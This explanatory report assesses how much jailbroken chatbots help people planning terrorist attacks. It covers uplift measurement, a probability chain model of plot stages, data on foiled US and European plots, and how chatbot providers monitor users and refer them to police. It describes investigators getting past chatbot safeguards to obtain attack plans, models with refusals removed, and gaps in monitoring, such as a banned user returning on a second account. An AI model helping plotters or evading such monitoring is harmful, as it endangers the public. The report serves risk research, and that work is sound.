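# What jailbroken chatbots can and cannot do for people planning terrorist attacks

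## What counts as help, and how the steps of a plot combine

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. The companies behind them train them to refuse requests for help with violence, but users keep finding ways past the refusals. Governments, AI companies and researchers have been trying to work out how much, if at all, a chatbot helps someone planning an attack beyond what they could get from a search engine, a library and the people they already know.

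*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gave an early warning that AI assistants could give "orders of magnitude more people" the skills for bioterrorism and raise the risk in proportion. Terrorism researchers tend to start from the fact that most plots fail, and that lack of knowledge is only one reason. Informants, tips from the public, poor secrecy and lack of materials stop many of them. The effect of a chatbot's help therefore depends on everything else a plot needs to succeed, as well as on how much the chatbot adds to what a person knows.

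### Uplift is a difference

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a chatbot than without it. The baseline is what people achieve with the other sources available, usually ordinary internet search. A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so experimenters randomly assign similar people to a group with the chatbot or a group without it, and compare the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study in much this way.

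In a hypothetical trial, 30 of 100 novices complete a task with a chatbot's help. If 28 of 100 similar novices complete it with a search engine, the uplift is 2 percentage points. If only 3 do, the uplift is 27 points. The chatbot may have given identical answers in both cases, so nobody could work out the uplift from its answers alone.

The fact that a chatbot answered doesn't show how much it helped. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported on covert tests of four widely used chatbots. Its investigators triggered the safeguards on every platform, got around them, and obtained attack plans, which GAO then checked for feasibility through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. This is strong evidence that the safeguards failed and that the plans weren't nonsense. But GAO also noted that the information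 "wasn't new" and that the chatbots had assembled it within hours "rather than weeks or months", which suggests that they saved time. Measuring how much time they saved, or finding out whether they would let anyone succeed who would otherwise have failed, requires a comparison with people doing the same work without a chatbot.

The word "uplift" causes confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how four organisations use it. The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute uses it to mean help to bad actors with harmful tasks. Anthropic has a similar focus but no methodological definition, and OpenAI has used the word for changes between versions of a model. The word also implies improvement, but a chatbot that gives confident wrong advice can leave its user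 worse off. A figure for uplift is hard to interpret without knowing whose performance it describes, on which task, and against what baseline.

It is also hard to keep AI out of the baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI-written answers and that people in a control group can use a chatbot at home after the session. Either would shrink the measured difference between the groups without changing how much a chatbot helps. One remedy is to use a baseline from a past year. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI's safety framework measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

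Comparing each new model only with the previous one is the worst choice because, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, each step can look small while the total risk keeps growing. If ten releases in a row each increased the risk by 10% over the previous one, each might seem tolerable, but the final risk would be about 2.6 times the original risk.

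### Safeguards, jailbreaks and open-weight models

Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that a provider uses to prevent misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a full set could fit together. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Separate programs called classifiers check each request and each answer, block what looks harmful and log the incident. Suspicious users face suspension, then a ban, and identity checks make it harder for them to open a new account. In extreme cases, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities.

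A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to give answers its safeguards are meant to block. It does not teach the model anything, so the user gets at most what the model could already do, and quite possibly less. Clymer and colleagues use this limit as the top of the scale in their proposed tests, which score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the same model with no safeguards. A successful jailbreak also does not switch off the monitoring. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate of attempts to bypass safeguards had been falling up to early 2026 but remained relatively high.

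A user may not need a jailbreak with an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's answers. Anyone can download the model, run it on their own computer and alter it, including by removing its refusals. The provider cannot ban these users, monitor their conversations or recall the copies. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If the gap stays that short, safeguards on closed models mostly delay access to a given level of capability, unless the developers of open models keep the dangerous material out of the training data.

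Getting an answer from a chatbot is different from benefiting from it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a study of cyberattacks, separated the two by asking experts how likely an attacker was to succeed, assuming the attacker already had access to the model's abilities through a jailbreak or the weights.

### The chain model

A plot broadly has five parts. Someone has to want to carry out an attack and keep wanting to (intent), be able to do what the plan requires (skill), and get what it requires (materials). They have to keep the authorities, and anyone who might report them, from finding out (staying undetected), and then carry out the attack (execution). Real plots do not follow this order neatly, and plotters have to stay undetected throughout.

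The simplest model starts with a person who already intends an attack and multiplies the chances of passing each remaining stage. Anterola and colleagues use the same structure for cyber and biological attacks, where each number is the chance of passing a stage given that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones. The table shows an example with numbers invented only to illustrate the arithmetic.

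| Stage | Chance of passing (invented) | Overall success if this stage became certain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.2 | 9% | 5 times |
| Materials | 0.5 | 3.6% | 2 times |
| Staying undetected | 0.3 | 6% | 3.3 times |
| Execution | 0.6 | 3% | 1.7 times |

The plot's chance of success is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.018, or 1.8%. If a chatbot taught perfectly, raising skill from 0.2 to 1, the chance of success would rise fivefold to 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.09, or 9%. The plot would still fail more than nine times in ten.

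The same limit applies to any stage. If the chance of passing one stage is p and the product of the chances for all the others is R, the overall chance of success is p × R. A tool that helps with only that stage can at most raise p to 1, which makes the overall chance R and so multiplies it by 1/p. For a hard stage (p = 0.2), that is a factor of five, but for an easy one (p = 0.95) it is an increase of only about 5%.

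Imperfect help increases the chance of success by less. Raising a stage's probability from p to q multiplies the plot's chance of success by q/p. If only half of the planners in the example got usable answers from the chatbot, average skill would rise to 0.6 and the chance of success to 5.4%.

Under the formula, help matters most at the bottleneck, the step that most limits a plot's chance of success. Anterola and colleagues conclude that in biological attacks, very large gains at the steps that depend on information may barely raise the overall chance of success while physical obstacles, and those that rest on tacit knowledge (practical skill that written instructions convey badly), remain. But they think these barriers are eroding as laboratory automation improves, and they treat the weakest-link argument as an assumption that holds only for a limited time. The argument is also reassuring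 only while help is confined to one step, because the ceilings on the gains from each step multiply. In the example, if plotters were certain both to have the skill and to stay undetected, their chance of success would rise from 1.8% to 30%.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states and equally well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but that modest improvements can matter more in absolute terms. In an invented example, a capable group has a chance of 0.8 for skill, 0.9 for materials, 0.6 for staying undetected and 0.8 for execution, so it succeeds about 35% of the time. Perfect skill would raise that to 43%. The group's chance of success grows by only a quarter, while the novice's grows fivefold, but the group gains 8.6 percentage points and the novice 7.2.

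### Where the model misleads

Multiplying the probabilities for each stage is valid only if each one describes people who have passed the earlier stages. Analysts seldom have such numbers and are tempted to use averages for all planners, which mislead because people who are good at one stage tend to be good at others. Suppose there are only two stages, skill and execution, and half the planners have a 0.9 chance of passing each, while the other half have a 0.1 chance. The average at each stage is 0.5, which suggests that 25% succeed, but 41% do, nearly all of them from the able half. If everyone is then given perfect skill, the averages predict that success will double from 25% to 50%. The true rate rises only from 41% to 50%, because the less able half gain most from the help and 90% of them still fail at execution. Anterola and colleagues try to deal with this in their biological model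 by estimating each stage separately for each level of expertise. They acknowledge that their cyber model ignores the correlation between stages.

Stages also affect one another. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, notes that extensive experimentation exposes a group to surveillance. Skill and secrecy are therefore linked, and a tool that changes one may change the other. If help with one stage also makes another easier, the gain can exceed 1/p. If the chatbot's provider notices the planner, some of the gain is lost.

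A harder problem is that planners choose what to attempt. CSIS describes terrorist groups as mostly conservative, favouring methods they know to be reliable because they lose people and support when they fail. People who pick a plan within their abilities already have a high chance of passing the skill stage, so by the 1/p rule a chatbot can improve their odds only a little. But a planner with a chatbot might choose a different plan, with its own chain of probabilities, and the rule doesn't cover that change. Choice also matters within a stage. If a planner has two independent ways to complete a stage, each with a 0.3 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. An analyst who used 0.3 for that stage would understate the danger.

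Finally, the chain describes one attempt and leaves out how many people try. Anterola and colleagues include it in a larger formula, in which expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the harm that a success does. If 100 people each make an attempt with a 1.8% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 1.8. Suppose a chatbot encourages another 100 less able people to try, each with a 0.9% chance. The expected number of successful attacks rises to 2.7, but the average success rate falls to 1.35%, so researchers who looked only at success rates would wrongly conclude that the public had become safer.

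This makes the 2023 claim about orders of magnitude look weaker, though not absurd. Most people who can do something dangerous do not want to. Attacks would increase in proportion to the number of people with the skill only if those who newly gained it were as likely as those who already had it to want to attack and to complete the remaining stages.

It is uncertain how much the number of attempts matters in practice. The closest thing to an estimate comes from cybercrime, where Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack. The number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage all contributed to the added risk, and no single factor dominated. The nine experts they consulted about one of these scenarios disagreed far more about the quantities than about the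 probabilities. Researchers can check models of cybercrime against many past incidents and, to some extent, models of conventional terrorist attacks against datasets of plots. There is almost no record of sophisticated biological attacks, so the numbers assigned to the steps of such a plot are expert judgement.

### More people, more harm, less time

Uplift can take three forms, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Murray and colleagues use a related division for cyberattacks, in which uplift can raise the chance of success, increase the number of attacks, or let attackers reach larger or better defended victims.

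A chatbot may make more people able to carry out an attack by helping those who would almost certainly have failed at some stage of the plot. Trials with novices test for this effect. CSIS forecasts a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors but no surge in sophisticated attacks.

A chatbot's help may instead increase the harm per attack. If someone who would have succeeded anyway does more damage, the chain model does not capture the difference, because the chance of success is unchanged. A trial that scores only whether participants finish a task does not capture it either.

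A chatbot may also save time, and Clymer and colleagues model how saved time can lead to success. They combine two curves, one for how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of work and one for how much work novices will put in before they give up. Suppose that preparation takes twenty weeks and one in ten would-be attackers will persist that long. If a chatbot cuts this to five weeks and four in ten will persist that long, the number of serious attempts quadruples, even though nobody is more capable than twenty weeks of work would have made them. Faster reading changes little if the delay comes from something else, such as getting materials.

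Time spent getting around a chatbot's safeguards counts against the time its answers save. If getting around them takes longer than the answers save, the planner has gained no time, even if the chatbot eventually answers every question.

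## How terrorist plots end: evidence from failed and foiled cases

Putting real numbers into the chain model requires a record of plots that never became attacks, which many terrorism databases leave out. Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016) calls what the public usually sees "the proverbial tip of the iceberg". A few researchers have tried to measure the rest, using news reports, court papers and government statements. In their datasets, the authorities stop most known plots in the United States, usually because they hear of them early. Few of these plots last long enough to fail because the plotters lack skill. That would limit what a chatbot could change by teaching skills if the datasets fairly represent the people who set out to attack, but there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

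### What happened to 121 American plots

Martha Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson collected data on 121 jihadist plots against the United States and 314 in selected allied countries from 1993 to 2017. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), a brief from a research consortium at the University of Maryland, gives their results for the American plots. It covers the allied countries only briefly, reporting that plots there rose steeply after 2010 and that surveillance was the most common way of disrupting them, as in the United States.

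The researchers labelled each plot as completed, successful, failed, foiled or any combination of these. A plot was completed if the plotters carried out their plan to its final stage, whatever the physical effect. It was successful if they achieved the violent act they had planned, regardless of how many people it killed. It failed if the cause lay with the plotters, who had made a mistake or changed their minds. This is broader than the usual meaning of a failed attack, because it includes people who gave up before launching anything. A plot was foiled if someone intervened, whether the police, a relative or a member of the public.

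The labels overlap, so the table sorts the plots into separate groups. START gives all the numbers except the first, which follows by subtraction.

| Outcome | Plots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foiled only | 83 | 69% |
| Wholly successful | 15 | 12% |
| Partly successful, partly foiled | 7 | 6% |
| Failed and foiled | 7 | 6% |
| Failed only | 6 | 5% |
| Partly successful, with other parts failed and foiled | 2 | 2% |
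| Partly successful, partly failed | 1 | 1% |

Someone intervened in 99 of the 121 plots (82%). The plotters' own mistakes or changes of mind played a part in 16, but they ended the whole plot without anyone's intervention in only six.

For 114 plots, the researchers could also establish how far the plotters had got when the plot was discovered and how far they eventually got. More than half of these plots (61) were discovered at the earliest stage, when the plotters first communicated their intent. Another 20 were discovered while the plotters were acquiring what they needed, training or settling the plan. Thirty were discovered only when the plotters were carrying them out, and three only afterwards, for example through an arrest for something else.

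Early discovery usually stopped a plot before its final stage. Of the 81 plots discovered before that stage, only 12 went on to reach it. In most of those 12, undercover officers had supplied inert weapons and waited for the plotter to try to use them.

### Other counts, other rules

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) found a similar share in a different set of cases. Of 86 plots of every ideology against American targets from 1999 to 2009, the authorities stopped 68 (79%) before they were carried out. But the study counted only plots meant to cause casualties or catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure, which excluded more than 135 attacks on property by animal rights and environmental groups. None of those attacks was stopped in advance, and including them would have cut the share foiled to about 31%.

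Even a single event can be hard to classify. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, analysed 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans at home and abroad from 1987 to 2010. He included the attempt to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 because it killed nobody and did no significant damage. Strom and colleagues counted it as one of 18 executed plots because the attacker had launched it.

The share foiled also varies from place to place. In 2003, Petter Nesser of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment began a chronology of jihadist plots in Europe. In a 2019 lecture published by the University of Oslo, he said he includes every attack but leaves out a foiled plot if the plotters' identity, target and preparations are all uncertain. He estimates that in an average year about half of jihadist plots in Europe end before an attack, compared with about three-quarters in the United States.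 British authorities foiled 74% of the plots they faced, and French authorities foiled 41%.

Nesser had reached no firm conclusion about why these rates differ. If the plotters in Britain and France were broadly alike, the gap would mean a plot's chance of staying undetected depends as much on who is looking for it as on how careful the plotter is. An analyst could not then apply one country's estimate for that stage of the chain to another country, or assume that it will hold from one decade to the next.

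### Informants, tips, routine policing and mistakes

Informants appear in more unsuccessful American plots than any other cause researchers have counted. Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues (2016), in *American jihadi terrorism*, found that more than 64% of unsuccessful jihadist plots in the country between 1990 and 2014 involved a confidential informant. Undercover federal agents took part in 42%, so some plots involved both.

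START assigned each foiled plot one main cause. Surveillance accounted for 36%, followed by informants (29%), tips from the community (14%), interventions on the spot (13%), separate investigations (4%) and tips from family (3%). Dahl combined informants, undercover agents and public tips into one category, human intelligence, and found it in 66 of the 89 domestic plots that outsiders thwarted. Intercepted calls, email or internet traffic helped thwart only 11. START's larger figure for surveillance may reflect a broader definition, and its data also run seven years longer, into the period when many plotters were posting on social media.

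Tips and informants are hard to separate because a tip often leads investigators to use informants. In 2006, an employee of a shop in New Jersey told the police about a worrying video that customers had brought in for copying. The FBI then placed two informants among the men in the video and watched the group for 15 months before arresting them. Researchers would attribute this case to the employee's tip if they were counting first clues, but to the informants if they were counting investigative methods.

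Of the 68 first clues that Strom and colleagues counted, 20 came from members of the public, 20 from federal law enforcement, 15 from state and local police, and 13 from intelligence work. In 12 cases, someone outside the plot reported it to the authorities, and in another 12, a plotter tried to recruit someone who was actually an informant or an undercover agent. Only three full investigations began because analysts had linked separate pieces of information. Dahl concludes from his own cases, too, that the authorities mostly stop plots by finding out directly what the plotters are doing, and seldom by piecing together subtle hints. However, both studies used public sources, and intelligence agencies do not publicise most of their successes.

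A California case from December 2025 followed the usual pattern. *Anatomy of a Foiled Plot*, an analysis by the security consultancy TorchStone Global, draws on the criminal complaint against four people accused of planning attacks for New Year's Eve. The group had opened a public Instagram account in July, and its posts calling for violence drew the attention of law enforcement. The FBI sent in a paid informant. By late November the group trusted the informant enough to share its written plan, and an undercover FBI employee later joined too. Agents arrested the four on December 12 as they began practical preparations, and arrested a fifth person in Louisiana.

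In TorchStone Global's reading of the allegations in the complaint, the suspects knew they needed secrecy and discussed it at length, but they failed to vet the people they let in and had very little practical skill. A dataset would record this as a plot that an informant foiled, although the plotters' incompetence might have ended it anyway. The consultancy warns against taking much comfort from that incompetence, because amateurs can learn from early mistakes or find an expert to direct them.

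Routine policing stops fewer plots. In 12 of Strom and colleagues' 68 foiled cases, police found the plot while investigating something that did not look like terrorism. Half of these investigations concerned crimes that often support plots, such as robbery or counterfeiting. The others began with unrelated matters such as traffic stops and parole violations. Dahl attributes the foiling of eight domestic plots at least partly to chance encounters with alert officers, and of six to other police work.

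The plotters' own mistakes account for few of the known failures in these counts. Of the 176 unsuccessful plots Dahl studied, outsiders thwarted 128, and another 15 reached an attempt and then failed, sometimes through poor workmanship. The plotters called off nine, and Dahl could not establish why the remaining 24 failed.

Dahl acknowledges that studying only failures has a weakness, because informants and tips may have been just as common in plots that succeeded. The Homeland Security Institute's *Underlying Reasons for Success and Failure of Terrorist Attacks* (2007) offers a partial check, because its analysts compared successes with failures. They broke eight plots and attacks from 1994 to 2006 into steps and rated the factors that had helped or hindered each one. The most influential factors came before the execution phase. Even well-planned plots failed when the plotters neglected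 operational security, which means keeping their intentions, contacts and preparations secret. But lapses mattered only when someone noticed them and the authorities followed up. The study covered only eight cases, chosen because they were informative, so it can't be used to estimate how often any of this happens.

Strom and colleagues found earlier clues in 7 of the 18 executed plots in their study. In four of these, the authorities had not fully pursued the clue, and in the other three, the attacker had already drawn official attention. A leak therefore gives the authorities an opportunity to stop a plot, but they sometimes miss it.

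### People who act alone

Lone plotters got further than groups in three of the datasets. In Strom and colleagues' data, nearly 30% of plots by individuals reached execution, compared with 16% of those by groups. Nesser cites a 2016 study of European jihadists in which 57% of single attackers went undetected, compared with 26% of groups. START reports that 63% of actual or possible "lone wolves" had some success, which would be 12 of 19 people and would leave 13 partly or wholly successful plots among the other 102.

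The contrast in START's data is partly a result of how it defines a lone wolf. Two-thirds of its plots involved only one person, but it classes just 14% as the work of true lone wolves. The definition excludes anyone who met a person they thought was a fellow believer, which rules out many plotters whose only accomplice was an informant. The lone wolves who remain are therefore disproportionately people whom investigators never reached.

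Lone actors' advantage probably isn't only a matter of definition, because each extra member of a group is another person who may talk, and groups also do more that others can notice. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) cites an American study of 476 incidents, which found that groups engaged in three times as many preparatory acts as individuals. The same study found a lower rate of completed attacks among lone actors, so giving others less to notice does not always mean getting further. Replacing a human helper with a chatbot might remove the risk of that person talking, but it would add a risk of detection if the provider was monitoring conversations. However, many lone actors have no helper to replace. In the 2018 paper's own sample, 29% had outside help with preparation and 16% with planning.

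That sample consists of 55 lone actors in Europe and North America up to 2015, and the researchers coded each on 198 variables. Most of them leaked, meaning they revealed their motive or capability for violence to someone else, deliberately or not. Before the attack or arrest, 86% had told others about their extremist convictions, and 58% had given others the idea that they were involved in something suspicious and possibly violent. A third had said they wanted to commit an unspecified attack, and 26% had disclosed a specific intention, such as whom they planned to kill.

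Paul Gill and colleagues had found more disclosure of intent in a 2014 study of 119 lone actors, from which Schuurman and colleagues drew most of their cases. Family or friends knew of a specific intention to engage in terrorism in 64% of cases, and others knew details of the preparation in 58%. The two teams coded disclosure differently, so the 26% and the 64% do not measure the same thing. The claim that lone attackers "usually tell someone" is well supported for their beliefs, but whether it holds for their plans depends on how much detail counts as telling.

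Only 26% of the 55 took measures to keep the plot secret, and 27% were under suspicion of involvement in terrorism while they were preparing. Yet 74% carried out an attack, although some of these attacks failed. That figure can't be generalized to all lone actors, because the researchers picked cases with plentiful information about the planning, and an attack generates more reporting than an early arrest. The same choice may have raised the leakage figures, since some of that information comes from witnesses who remember a warning.

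Leakage is also much easier to recognise in hindsight. Schuurman and colleagues point out that many more people make threats than act on them. They add that the minority who avoid leaking and take secrecy seriously include some of the most dangerous lone attackers. We can learn little about those few from an average for the whole sample.

### What the datasets miss

Sting operations may inflate the number of foiled plots, because some plots might never have existed without an informant's encouragement or a weapon supplied by an undercover agent. Gruenewald and colleagues describe a 20-year-old who blamed an FBI informant's encouragement for his attempt to join fighters abroad. They also note that, up to 2016, no entrapment defence had succeeded in an American terrorism case.

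We can roughly estimate how much this could matter from START's percentages, which imply that informants were the main reason about 27 of its plots were foiled. Removing all 27 would lower the share foiled from 82% to 77%. Also removing the 34 or so that START attributes to surveillance would lower it to 63%. Even on this extreme assumption, outsiders intervened in most of the remaining plots.

Stings also raise the question of whether foiled plotters resemble those who succeed in killing. Gruenewald and colleagues compared foiled plotters with jihadists who had killed people in the United States, and doubted that the two groups were "the same breed". The foiled plotters were more often American citizens (52% against 28%) and more often had a prior arrest (38% against 20%). Their plots less often involved someone who had trained or fought abroad, though that difference was not statistically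 significant.

The foiled plotters may have meant to attack but lacked the skill. If so, they are the people a chatbot could help most, provided they weren't caught first. But the FBI has also investigated a wider range of people since 2001. If some of those it caught would never have attacked on their own, better instructions would have made little difference in their cases.

Abandoned plots create the opposite bias. Dahl knew of only nine, and noted that outsiders rarely learn of such cases. Someone who considers an attack, finds it too difficult and drops the idea leaves nothing for a researcher to count. Suppose another 200 people had quietly given up, in addition to START's 121 plots. The share foiled would then be 31%, and giving up would be the most common ending. Nobody knows the real number, but it matters here because a patient, encouraging chatbot seems most likely to affect people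 who stop when a task looks too hard.

Official accounts also introduce errors. Nesser warns that states can have an interest in exaggerating a plot, and that a case can look quite different at trial than in the first reports. Dahl cites a study of American cases against alleged international terrorists in the five years after September 2001, which found that only about one in five ended in a conviction.

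The figures may also be a poor guide to other kinds of attacker. Security services concentrated on jihadists after 2001, which is one reason they stopped so many jihadist plots. Nesser reports that the authorities also stop quite a few right-wing plots, but not as many. Strom and colleagues' data are more varied, with 20 white supremacist and 12 anti-government plots among the 86. The authorities seemed less successful against some of the smaller categories, such as anti-abortion plots, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

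Studies of individual attackers outside the jihadist samples find many warning signs, but less reliable responses to them. Almost a year before the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School, police prepared the paperwork to search one attacker's home after a complaint about his online boasts, but never carried out the search. In *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026) applied a standard checklist of 18 warning indicators to the man who committed the deadliest antisemitic attack in American history, and found 72% of them. The young man who killed three girls in Southport, England, in 2024 had a history of violence and, according to *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, a review of research on extreme beliefs, had been referred to government prevention programmes three times. Because these cases ended in killing, they can't show how often similar warnings lead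 to a successful intervention.

The hardest gap to fill in this evidence is how much skill matters. If none of START's plotters had made a mistake or changed their minds, and everything else had happened as it did, the number of wholly successful plots would have risen from 15 to 22, or from 12% to 18% of the total. For that set of plots, this is roughly the most that perfect instruction could have achieved without making anyone harder to catch or more ambitious. But the calculation depends on the police stopping the other plots just as before. An early arrest ends a plot before anyone can see whether the plotters were competent, and the Californian suspects were probably not the only ones who lacked both secrecy and skill. Such people's lack of skill makes little difference while they keep getting caught early, but it could become the main thing stopping them if they got better at staying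 hidden.

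## Secrecy: whether a chatbot hides a planner or exposes one

A chatbot could make a planner harder to catch by taking the place of a human adviser. It could also make the planner easier to catch, because most people use chatbots that run on a company's computers, and the company can scan the record of their conversations, report it to the police or hand it over in response to a legal demand. Which effect is larger depends on whether the planner would otherwise have had a human adviser and on what the company does with the record.

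### From the virtual planner to the chatbot

Before chatbots, some lone attackers took advice from people they had never met, whom terrorism researchers call virtual planners. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Rueben Dass of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore describes them as people in conflict zones who contacted others over social media and tried to motivate them to attack. Some also coached attackers through their preparations. Dass thinks lone actors have partly moved to chatbots for this support, though he doesn't think they have replaced humans.

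A human adviser was a risk to the planner because the authorities could intercept their messages, and an adviser found online might be an undercover agent. A chatbot removes that risk and is always available. Adam Hadley, who directs the online watchdog Tech Against Terrorism, told DW that having a "coach" is quite different from finding a manual.

Dass's view is an expert's reading of recent cases, and nobody has counted how many attackers made the switch. DW notes that security agencies often don't release details of how attackers used AI. Using a chatbot also doesn't always keep a planner away from other people. Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, found supporters of extremist groups swapping prompts and links to their conversations in messaging channels, and splitting the cost of subscriptions.

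Whether chatbots make planners easier to catch depends partly on how many would otherwise have had a human adviser. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a human adviser gives a plot away 40% of the time, while a chatbot's provider notices a planner and gets the police to act 20% of the time. Planners who replace an adviser with a chatbot halve their risk of being exposed in these ways, but those who never had an adviser go from no risk to 20%. Among the lone actors Schuurman and colleagues studied, 29% had outside help with preparation. If that share held generally and everyone switched to a monitored chatbot, the average risk of exposure would rise from about 12% (0.29 × 0.4) to 20%. On these assumptions, chatbots would make lone planners harder to catch on average only if providers caught fewer than about 12% of them.

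### What a provider can see and do

Nobody has published the real figure, but OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The company says automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. Trained staff read the flagged conversations in context and decide whether to dismiss the alert, ban the user or escalate the case. If an investigation finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others, the company notifies the police. OpenAI's rules also cover attempts to get around its safeguards, so a jailbreak can itself bring a user to the company's attention.

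Chatbot companies largely decide for themselves whether to report a user to the police. American law allows platforms to disclose user data in an emergency but sets no specific safety standard for them, according to APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on an early police referral.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not disclose how many referrals concerned specific people, how many concerned wider plots or how many led to arrests. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing those numbers.

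The referral that APPSO describes was not a terrorism case, but it shows how such a referral works. A 25-year-old former financial analyst in Florida had repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff in May 2026. Officers then visited the woman, who had kept screenshots of his harassment, and arrested him. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays a report in *USA Today*, notes that police often use chat logs as evidence but that cases reported by OpenAI are still rare.

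Rijo describes a similar case in Brazil, where police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian government. The man denies guilt.

In the Florida case, the file that police received contained the user's messages but none of ChatGPT's replies, and the Brazilian man's lawyer says the same is true of his client's file. Such a record can be strong evidence of intent, but it can't show whether the chatbot refused, repeated common knowledge or gave real help. Cases that reach court this way may therefore reveal little about uplift.

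Very few of a chatbot's many users are planning violence. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 500 of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else would produce 450 correct alerts and about 500,000 false ones. People then have to separate the real alerts from the false ones, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that "cannot keep up". OpenAI also acknowledges, in its account of how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations, that a risk is hard to recognise when it emerges only gradually across many ordinary-looking messages.

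Looser referral criteria would catch more planners but would also send police to the homes of more people who were only angry, unwell or writing fiction. They would also reduce users' privacy. In Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two users accuse OpenAI of misleading them about how private their conversations are, and allege that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

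### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed six people at a local school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained that an automated system had detected the attacker's account in June 2025. Human reviewers banned it but decided not to tell the police because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The attacker opened a second account. OpenAI has a system meant to catch banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the police had released her name.

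Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April 2026, and thirty other people who were at the school, including students and teachers, sued in September. Their central allegation, as reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), is that the company's investigators saw a credible threat of gun violence and recommended telling the police, but others overruled them. The plaintiffs who sued in September blame the public relations team. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part in the decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

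British Columbia has filed its own suit, which alleges that one phone call could have prevented the attack. The claim is hard to assess because the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT are still secret. OpenAI has refused to give them to the province, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). Nobody outside the case can tell whether they contained a plan or violent fantasies, or how ChatGPT replied. When the province sued, no court had tested the allegations, and OpenAI had asked a court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that the matter belongs in a Canadian court.

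Even a prompt referral would only have given the police a tip. They might have visited her and found grounds to act, or they might have done nothing, as when police prepared a search of one Columbine attacker's home but never carried it out. Still, a referral would have given them eight months to investigate. The ban alerted only the attacker, who later regained access.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. Al-Sibai reported for *Futurism* in 2025 that the company's stated rule was that it "may refer" a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. By February 2026 the company no longer expected a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account if it discovered the account today. Under the April 2026 rule, which omits the word "may", the company notifies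 the police when the risk is imminent and credible.

It is unclear when the criteria changed. O'Leary's letter dates the work with outside experts to "several months ago", and Global News got no answer when it asked for the exact date. If the change came before the attack, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, but the letter mentions no such review. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister asked in March for such a review of every message flagged in the previous year.

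Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, suggests that AI companies should file reports of suspicious activity with federal investigators, as banks do, according to SFist (2026). That would reduce the companies' discretion and make reporting more consistent, but investigators would have to sort through many of the false alarms that the companies now discard.

### Florida State University and chat logs as evidence

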